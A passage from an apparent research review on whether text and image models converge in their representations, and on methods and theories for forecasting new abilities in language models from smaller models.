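To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They take as a threshold the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then subtract this threshold from the real score and divide the result by the distance from the threshold to 1. For example, if the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. Real scores below the threshold become zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*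 (2026), which uses the same method, explains that each shuffle must be the same for all layers of a model, so that it breaks only the link with the other model and keeps the relations between the model's own layers intact.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models from the original test. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The nearest-neighbour score compares only ten neighbours, so its chance level is low and doesn't depend on vector length.

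They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had also found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred to count neighbours partly because the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

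### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues question what agreement on neighbours means in such a small collection. They used the same 1,024 items but searched for each item's neighbours in much larger collections, using DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters.

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
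| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. A small collection may contain only one other car, so both models will place it nearest to a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model may place a car photographed from the same angle nearest, while the language model places a caption about the same type of car nearest, so the results no longer match even though both are reasonable.

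The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, always comparing the closest 1% of items. The models therefore still agree about broad similarities in the larger collection. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues found after their correction is also about broad similarities, because they too compared ten neighbours among about a thousand items.

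A stricter test would lower any imperfect score, so the fall alone doesn't show that text and images lead to different representations. But two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared using large collections and few neighbours. Models of the same modality can therefore agree on fine distinctions that text and image models mostly don't agree on.

Captions leave out a lot, which could explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet images and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words. With these longer captions, the agreement between a language model and a vision model was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest patterns. It was only 51–58% when measured by comparing the full ranking of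 distances. The rankings agreed best when the researchers kept just the three strongest patterns in each model's vectors, and agreed less as they added finer ones.

Text and image models mainly share broad structure, but they also share some fine structure when the captions are detailed enough. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, their agreement reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models.

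Pairing every image with exactly one caption is also a problem. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) had already objected in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* that neither an image nor a caption uniquely determines the other. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image, or more images per caption, the nearest-neighbour score fell. But they attribute the drop to the score itself, because a version adapted to multiple matches stayed stable.

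### Does agreement keep rising with better models?

The hypothesis also implies that agreement should keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones, and compared each model's agreement with DINOv2 to its scores on MMLU, GSM8K, the science exam ARC and a logic test. The recent models scored higher on these tests, but their agreement levelled off instead of following the line fitted to older models. Guessing the average agreement would have been more accurate than extending that line.

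The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday descriptions. We would expect this if agreement with vision comes from the statistics of text, because much of a recent model's reasoning skill comes from further training. But they found the same levelling off among models without that training, so further training can't be the whole explanation.

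In reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested whether the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the image, were hiding the trend. It compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer image-only model, on several sets of captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its agreement with DINOv3.

| Captions | Correlation |
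|---|---|
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia: short, often uninformative | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 |

The correlation remained strong when the researchers shortened the DOCCI captions, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and describe what is visible. But with only 21 models, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% range for the correlation of 0.66 is about 0.3 to 0.85, which includes the value for Wikipedia. There is good evidence of a trend on DOCCI, but weaker evidence that the trend is stronger there than on the other captions.

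On DOCCI, agreement with vision models also correlated with ARC scores (0.73) but not significantly with GSM8K scores. This may be because MMLU and ARC test general knowledge of the world, which vision models may partly share, while GSM8K mainly tests arithmetic.

The Munich group again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their reply concerns whether broad agreement keeps rising and does not contradict the finding about fine structure. They also found that broad agreement remains incomplete. The best pairs of separately trained text and image models scored just over 0.3 on detailed captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

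Those text models scored higher than CLIP's own text and image encoders, which had learned to match captions with images. The text models were language models trained further to give similar texts similar vectors, so the comparison didn't test ordinary chatbots. It still shows that two encoders can work well together even when they give the same items different nearest neighbours.

### When two encoders must agree

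Most of this evidence consists of correlations across existing models. Balestriero and LeCun instead try to prove when separately trained encoders must agree. Their theorem covers JEPAs, which learn to give paired items similar vectors. The argument is short:

1. Suppose there is a finite number of scenes, each with one photograph and one caption that belong to no other scene. A rule that assigns vectors to photographs is then also a rule that assigns vectors to scenes, and so is a rule for captions.
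2. Suppose the training pairs connect the same scenes, equally often, in both modalities. The image encoder and the text encoder then have exactly the same problem to solve, stated in terms of scenes.
3. Suppose this problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, and that training finds it. Both encoders then give each scene the same vector, up to a rotation.

The proof is simple because it makes strong assumptions about unlimited data, perfect training, and pairs that match across modalities. Its third step can also fail if both items in every pair show the same scene, because many different solutions are then equally good.

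Balestriero and LeCun also prove a weaker result for training pairs that differ between modalities. The encoders can then disagree only up to a limit, which depends on how much the pairings differ and how clearly the strongest patterns stand out from the rest. In 300 small simulated worlds, the disagreement never exceeded 18% of this limit. The mathematics also suggests that patterns that stand out clearly will align but weaker ones need not, which could explain why real models agree more about broad categories than about details.

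The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that the next-token loss has a similar form. One part rewards a match between a passage and its next token, and another keeps the model from matching everything. But the best solutions for this loss are unique only up to a more general linear map, which can stretch vectors as well as rotate them. They therefore treat poor alignment under next-token prediction as a hypothesis to test, not a consequence of their theorem.

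### Is next-token prediction an inefficient route?

To test it, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on the texts that accompany web images. The JEPA learned to match different texts about the same image, while another network of the same size learned to predict the next token. Neither received any images. The table gives the scores of both networks and two much larger language models with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test.

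| Text model | Parameters | Training samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 900 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA | 109 million | 900 million | 0.184 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | – | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | – | 0.154 |

The claim that next-token prediction needs 42 times as many samples comes from the first two rows. The number is approximate because the researchers did not score earlier versions of the next-token model, which might have reached 0.11 sooner, and because the two runs used different training settings. Each JEPA sample also contains three texts, so the difference in tokens is only 14-fold. But a more direct comparison supports the claim. With smaller networks trained on 21.6 million samples each, the JEPA scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

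The source of the texts matters more. An image-captioning program generated most of them from the pictures themselves. The training data also recorded which texts belonged to the same picture, information that ordinary text lacks. The content of the captions can't explain the JEPA's advantage, since the next-token model was trained on them too. But the result doesn't show that a JEPA could do equally well on books and web pages. The 0.184 also depends somewhat on luck, because four training runs averaged 0.168 and one reached only 0.121.

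Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that agreement with vision models measures how capable a model is. The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, agreed with DINOv2 more than a language model over 600 times its size did. Larger language models may agree more with vision models because they predict text better, but the choice of training pairs can affect agreement more than size does. All these scores compare only each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they don't show that the JEPA shares the vision model's finer distinctions.

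### Moving a word between models

Similar representations need not affect a model's output in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether they do by changing models' activations. For each word, they calculated the vector that, when added at a chosen layer, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation to turn one model's word vectors into another's, using some of the words both models share, and tested it on others.

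Between language models, the rotation recovered 92% of the effect of the best linear map. The arrangement of these word vectors became more similar across model families as the models grew, but only up to about one billion parameters.

The rotation also worked on a model that accepts images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to the activations that Qwen3-VL computes from a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. When they made this change to only half of a picture, the model reported the new animal only in that half.

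Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could explain its similarity to a language model. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without reading any text. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the right category about 20-fold on average, and all 437 combinations of classifier and language model showed some effect in both directions.

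But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and about two thirds of it also applied to related categories. In the opposite direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. The two models therefore partly agree, and much of their agreement is again about broad categories.

People had also chosen the classifiers' categories and labelled the training images, so human concepts entered the training even without text. Vision models that learned without labels, including DINOv2, showed no such agreement, although DINOv2's activations do agree with language models' in the neighbour tests. The method simplifies by treating the effect of a small change as linear, averaging it over many contexts, and using only words that form a single token. It also needs a list of matching words or category names to fit the rotation, so it can't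 show that the models would find the correspondence unaided.

### What agreement would show about sight

In all the neighbour tests, the language model receives a caption and only the vision model receives the picture. A high score means the language model organises descriptions much as a vision model organises images. Huh and colleagues accept that even a text-only model with a perfect score couldn't take a photograph as input.

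A shared representation could make it easier to connect a language model to an image model. Balestriero and LeCun trained a network, using text alone, to reconstruct captions from the vectors of their text JEPA. They then took vectors for photographs from the image model DINOv2, rotated them to fit the text vectors, and had the network write captions from them. They fitted the rotation on captioned images from a different collection. The captions scored 0.67 on a standard measure of closeness to human captions, compared with 0.04 for a random rotation. Little besides the rotation had to be learned from paired examples, but the system still needed DINOv2 to process the images.

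Agreement doesn't directly measure how well such a system would work, as the lower neighbour scores of CLIP's encoders show. It also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that similarity measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activations occurs for dogs and sometimes for wolves seen at night, it might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a wolf at night. Even perfect agreement between two models on when the pattern occurs wouldn't settle which of these it represents.

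The agreement found so far between text and image models would mostly help a system tell a dog from a car, and would help much less with finer distinctions, such as the angle of the car in the photograph. Language models that predict text better have tended to agree more with vision models about broad categories, but Koepke and colleagues found that this advantage almost disappeared when they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among a million items. On present evidence, training on more text does not bring a language model much closer to a vision model's finer distinctions.

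## How well can new abilities be forecast today?

Developers have to decide how to train a large model before anyone can test it, so they want to use small models to predict its abilities. Several methods for doing this sometimes succeed. They differ mainly in what the forecaster needs to know beforehand. An ability is easiest to forecast when small models already have it to a slight degree.

### Extending a curve that has already begun

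OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in forecasting. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

It then forecast a score. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems, and found that the result roughly follows a power law in training computation C:

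−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models. In an invented example, models trained with 1/100,000, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the final computation have values of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.2. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the value by 0.8, so three more increases bring it to about 1.64. These values correspond to typical (geometric average) pass rates of 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.1% for the small models and a forecast of 19% for the large one.

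OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI published a graph for. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

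The method can't handle a problem that small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model would solve at least once in many attempts. It made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most likely to show up.

OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is difficult because good bets win and bad bets lose in all the solved examples in the prompt, but not in the final question. That question might describe someone who had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happened to win. A model that has inferred from the examples that any winning bet was worth taking will approve of this one. Among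 earlier models, larger ones did worse on the task, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

### From computation to loss to score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast multiple-choice scores in two steps. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on different amounts of text.

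1. For each test, they measured the task loss, which is the model's surprise at the text of the correct answer. They fitted the usual scaling law to it and extended the law to larger models.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy. It starts near the guessing level when the loss is high, rises steeply, and levels off near 100%. They had about 1,400 points for this curve because they also tested versions of the models saved during training.

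They then forecast the scores of two much larger models, one with seven billion parameters and four trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and five trillion tokens. Training the small models took less than 1% of the computation needed to train both large ones. On MMLU and three tests of everyday knowledge, the forecasts were within two percentage points for both models. The average error over all eight tests was about four points. The forecasts were worst on the harder part of the ARC science exam, where they missed by about 17% of the true score.

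Bhagia and colleagues could partly predict which forecasts would be unreliable. The more a small model's task loss on a test fluctuated near the end of training, the less accurate the forecast for that test tended to be (a correlation of 0.82).

Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data has produced errors of more than 30 points, but a different formula can make direct prediction work. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error of less than three points when predicting accuracy from training computation alone, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any used to fit the formula. The fit excluded every model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy.

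The two-step forecasts also avoid the flat part of the curve. Bhagia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave its full text a higher probability per byte than the alternatives. Small models can do this to some extent. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, which they note models can't do until they have several billion parameters. So their accurate forecast for MMLU is not a forecast of the jump in MMLU scores that other researchers reported. In the letter format, all 16 small models would have been close to guessing, so there would have been no rise from which to estimate the curve.

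### Predicting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation, so a single curve relating computation to scores fits them badly. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the scores themselves.

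They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. One such sum, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Three numbers can therefore summarize a model's scores on many tests with little loss. Within a model family, the first number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation.

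This pattern in abilities is like the pattern in the properties of known substances that let Engels's chemists predict new ones. To forecast performance on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the three numbers into a score. They tried it on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With dozens of models instead of the usual three to five, the apparent jumps became smooth but steep curves.

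For the two language tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and forecast the scores of 30 models trained with more. For arithmetic they used only weaker models, because many of the 47 could do the sums almost perfectly. The forecasts were accurate about where scores would rise, and much better than forecasts based on computation alone. In May 2024 they published their formulas to forecast the scores of models that did not exist yet. Four months later they checked these forecasts against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found the forecasts accurate.

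This is better evidence than a fit to old data, but the forecaster needs the new model's scores on the standard tests, which exist only once someone has trained the model. For a model still being planned, the forecaster must first predict the three numbers, which adds a second source of error. At least some of the weaker models must also score slightly above chance on the task. Ruan and colleagues report that they could use weaker models to forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. However, they had only two strong models to check on one set of agent tasks and one on the other.

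### Why many forecasts fail

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and 12 sets of questions. On the harder ARC questions, the log probability of the correct answer rose reliably with computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

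Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the text of the correct answer a probability of 1% and the wrong one 0.5%. A larger model, which is better at predicting what comes next, gives them 3% and 6%. The correct answer has become three times as probable, as a scaling law might predict, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 33%, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

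A continuous score doesn't solve this problem. The Brier score, which the mirage paper used to smooth out jumps, tracked computation more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the correct answer's share of the probability, because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes wrong answers. It improved some forecasts, but on MMLU it raised the error from about 1% of the true score to almost 20%. Their simpler method may work on MMLU because it forecasts an average over thousands of questions, and the variations in individual questions largely cancel out.

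Successful forecasts on a few tests may also make abilities look more predictable than they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved in a straight line with a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or jumped.

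The 39% figure applies to one kind of curve and one set of experiments. An S-shaped curve might describe some of the jumps, but a forecaster can't locate its steep part using only points from the flat part. The trend can also depend on the experimental setup. In one study, scores on a common-sense test went up and down as the loss fell. Another study used the same training datasets but a different number of answer options, and its scores on that test followed a clean curve. Another test appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar.

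The choice of text for measuring the loss can change which training data looks better. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, one collection seemed to produce better conversational question answering at a given loss. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that forecasting is difficult partly because of how researchers train their small models. The loss follows a scaling law in models with as few as four million parameters, but only if researchers find nearly the best training settings for each size. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. The team could not see the law when it tried four or 16 combinations of settings per size. The law was visible with 64 combinations,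 and with 256 it was accurate enough to forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model from models of up to 34 million.

Extending the law much further is risky. Lourie and Cho's team fitted it separately to several samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely. The team also relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, and warns that this holds only while the training data stay the same. When a developer adds new kinds of text, a forecast of the loss may no longer indicate what the model can do.

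*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes the variety of these curves as a major obstacle and tries to forecast scores without assuming a fixed formula.

### Finding a threshold before any model reaches it

A forecast is most useful, and hardest to make, when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made forecasts using the fact that an ability appears earlier when a small model is trained further on examples of the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat this same effect as a source of misleading comparisons.

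Snell and colleagues describe a score that stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × (E − L) when L is below E, and B otherwise

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. Researchers fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and found that E moved towards weaker models with more examples. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

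As a hypothetical example, suppose a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples starts to improve at a loss of 2.30. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 2.15, and with 100 it is 2.00. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by 0.15, so with five examples it should be about 1.80. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would expect the ability to appear in a later model. The real formula is slightly more flexible and allows the size of each drop to vary.

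To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. They compared the forecasts with the thresholds they found when they included models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 in loss of the true threshold. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could have made the forecast. The table compares the computation needed to train the first model past the threshold with that used for the best model in the forecast.

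| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's coding score across a thousandfold increase in computation, but its small models could already solve some of the problems. Even a fourfold increase is smaller than many of the steps between models. PaLM's largest version used about ten times as much computation as the next largest, so this method might not have predicted an ability that appeared between them.

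Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They estimated that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. In their earlier tests, they counted a forecast with an error of 0.1 in loss as a success. At this scale, an error that large would correspond to almost a threefold difference in model size, because loss differs by only about 0.15 between 70 and 325 billion parameters.

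Snell and colleagues' method needs examples with correct answers, which may not exist for an ability that combines many skills. It also assumes that a model's loss determines when the model acquires the ability. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that success can also depend on the random seed used in training. The range Snell and colleagues give for the threshold reflects uncertainty in their fitted curve and doesn't account for variation between training runs.

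### Reading a precursor inside the network

If researchers know how a network performs a task, they can watch for the first part of the mechanism during training. Howe (2026) tried this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so when the previous-token head appears, it might signal that the ability will follow.

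Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. An alarm went off when a previous-token head reached a fixed strength, typically 975 steps before the model acquired induction. Models that triggered the alarm earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

That correlation is less impressive on its own than it looks. An alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning, because it detected the change only once it was under way. The arrival times also fell in a narrow range, so guessing 6,525 steps for every model would have been off by at most 875 steps in either direction. Howe's alarm narrowed the prediction to an interval 300 steps wide, which contained the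 true time for all 15 models held out of the calibration.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new models. The rule gave a correct interval for all ten models that had a wider network and training text with fewer repetitions, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

A useful alarm must also stay silent when the ability is not coming. Howe trained ten models on text without repetitions, where induction would not help, and five models with only one layer, which can't learn induction. There were no false alarms. But in those texts a previous-token head had little use apart from induction. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The alarm went off in all ten models trained on this language, though none of them could acquire induction.

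An alarm that required two signals fixed this. It went off only when a previous-token head had formed and the model had begun to copy slightly better than chance. It gave no false alarms in either language, and it gave about 1,900 steps' warning in the trap language. Designing it required understanding why the first alarm had failed, and it might still fail in another language.

The fixed interval of 975 steps also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and ability grew 2.3-fold, and halving the number of examples per step had almost the same effect. The ratio of the ability's step to the alarm's step was more stable. Across 80 runs it was about 1.19, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would be expected near step 5,950. A forecast based on this ratio was right for all five models in a further test, but Howe has no explanation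 for the ratio.

This result differs from a forecast for a large model in several ways. Researchers knew the precursor of induction because they had already studied the finished mechanism, and they lack this knowledge for most abilities that concern developers. A developer also usually trains a large model once, without the dozens of comparison runs that calibrated the alarm or the blocked runs that revealed its false alarms. Forecasts can also fail when the training method changes. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave no useful warning on models trained differently.

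Howe also found that the previous-token head came first in all the larger public models examined, Pythia and two generations of OLMo. This supports the order of events, but not the timing. The five series of Pythia models that Howe examined had one run per configuration, and all acquired induction by the same saved version, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia runs with ten seeds, which offer more variation, but most of the saved versions from those runs are too far apart to measure a short warning.

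### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of these forecasts relate a score to pretraining. Current systems also go through reinforcement learning, and many write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Both can raise a score without changing the pretraining loss. A jump in score between two released systems is therefore weak evidence about the effect of more text, unless the two had comparable later training and reason at comparable length.

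Later training can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training models on a test's tasks can make scores appear more predictable, while mixing the effect of computation with that of a model's release date. A curve fitted to several years of models may then partly reflect changes in developers' practices.

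Ruan and colleagues tested whether the benefit of prompting a model to write out intermediate steps can be forecast. Using models without instruction training, they fitted one curve to scores on mathematical word problems with direct answers, and another to scores when the prompt asked for intermediate steps. Both curves, fitted to weaker models, forecast the scores of stronger ones fairly well, and the benefit of writing out the steps grew as models improved. It is therefore possible to forecast the effect of a known technique, but this one changes only the prompt, and the result doesn't show that the same method can forecast the effects of reinforcement learning.

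Methods that use pretraining loss also depend on models with the same loss having similar abilities. Snell and colleagues warn that this may not be true of models trained in other ways, such as by imitating a stronger model. It is even less likely to be true if one of the models has had extensive reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting when and forecasting which

Every method described here starts with an ability that someone has named. OpenAI chose programming problems, Snell and colleagues had examples of each task, and Howe knew which attention head to watch. Such methods can help estimate when a known ability will appear, but they can't produce a list of the abilities a larger model will have.

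Forecasts of overall performance don't identify which new abilities a model will gain. Averages over many tests usually follow clearer trends than individual tests, but they don't show which scores changed. If the average over 50 tests rises by two percentage points, the model may have improved by two points on each of them, or it may have gone from 0% to 100% on one and stayed the same on the rest. A forecast of the average could be exactly right in both cases.

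Developers could write tests for many possible abilities and apply Snell and colleagues' method to each. This would catch more surprises, but only among the abilities somebody had thought to test. A warning signal that didn't require naming the ability in advance would be more useful. Howe tried one such signal, a statistical measure of internal activity that needed no labelled answers, on networks that learned by grokking. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. In a planned follow-up, it gave false alarms and turned out to respond largely to the changes Howe had made to the training rather than to the approaching ability.

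Some image abilities would have been easier to forecast than others. In Han and colleagues' study, scores on questions about pictures generally rose gradually, so a forecaster who had chosen those tests could have extended the trends. It would have been much harder to foresee that text-trained models could compress photographs. The largest of Delétang and colleagues' three small transformers did worst on images, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have wrongly expected Llama 2 to fail as well.

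## What theory would predict new abilities in advance?

A theory of new abilities would let a developer work out from the training text and training plan which abilities a model will gain and when, including abilities that no existing model has. Today's forecasting methods, by contrast, need somebody to name the ability first.

Whether the ability is adding long numbers or counting the dogs in a photograph, such a theory would need:

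1. a list of the skills that predicting the text requires, such as adding two digits or carrying a one
2. how much each skill lowers the loss when the model uses it
3. how often the text requires it
4. which other skills it depends on, as carrying depends on adding digits
5. when training finds it, given the size of the model and the amount of text
6. how it becomes an ability that people notice, such as getting whole sums right

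None of the main candidates supplies all six. They differ in which ones they derive, which they assume and which they leave out.

### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the quantisation model as an explanation of how the loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly. The first of its three hypotheses is that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. The second is that training finds the most useful ones first. The third is that a few are needed constantly and most are needed rarely, with the frequency falling as a power of the skill's rank.

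Suppose the frequency falls as rank^−1.5. The text then requires the second skill about 35% as often as the first, and the hundredth a thousandth as often. Suppose also that each prediction needs one skill, and that every skill saves the same amount of loss when the model uses it. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

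(n + 1)^−1.5 + (n + 2)^−1.5 + … ≈ 2 × n^−0.5

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Skill ranked 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | absent |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | absent |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | present |

Going from 100 to 10,000 skills cuts the avoidable loss tenfold. Along the way, the skill ranked 5,000 goes from absent to present, but only about one prediction in 920,000 needs it, so gaining it barely changes the average loss. Scores would jump on a test that depends on this skill alone, but improve gradually on a test that draws on skills of widely different ranks. Michaud and colleagues explain the two kinds of curve in BIG-bench this way.

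The model also relates the number of skills a network learns to its size and the amount of training text. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, learning 100 times as many skills takes a network 100 times as large. If training instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, learning 100 times as many skills takes 1,000 times as much text, because the rarer skills appear less often.

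Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to work out whether three particular positions contained an odd number of ones. A label identified the puzzle, and some puzzles were much more common than others. The average loss fell roughly as the model predicts, while the networks learned individual puzzles abruptly. Smooth scaling can therefore come from many small jumps, at least in data designed to have the right structure.

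The test on real language was much weaker. In the Pythia models, loss fell as model size to the power −0.083, after the researchers excluded one large model that didn't fit the curve. By their theory, the frequency of skills should then fall as rank^−1.083. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped them by which parameters mattered for predicting them. Some groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell as rank^−1.24, which the researchers count as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But a range of 1.04 to 1.44 would fit almost any plausible scaling law. Doubling a model's size would cut its avoidable loss by 3% at one end of that range and by 26% at the other.

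As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The few abrupt drops could also be noise, because the study had only one training run per model size.

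Usefulness alone probably doesn't determine the order in which models learn skills, either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model predicts how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Some skills are also harder to find than others. Frequency can't explain two results from the parity task that Baherwani and colleagues used to study attention patterns. Every example required every output, yet runs with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders. MLP-Mixer, a different network design, also did about ten times better than a transformer at learning which positions mattered.

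The power law is also an assumption. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law by assuming that, among the obstacles training has to overcome, high ones are exponentially rarer than low ones. This replaces one assumption about the skills with another. Both accounts place skills in an order of learning, but neither identifies what each skill is.
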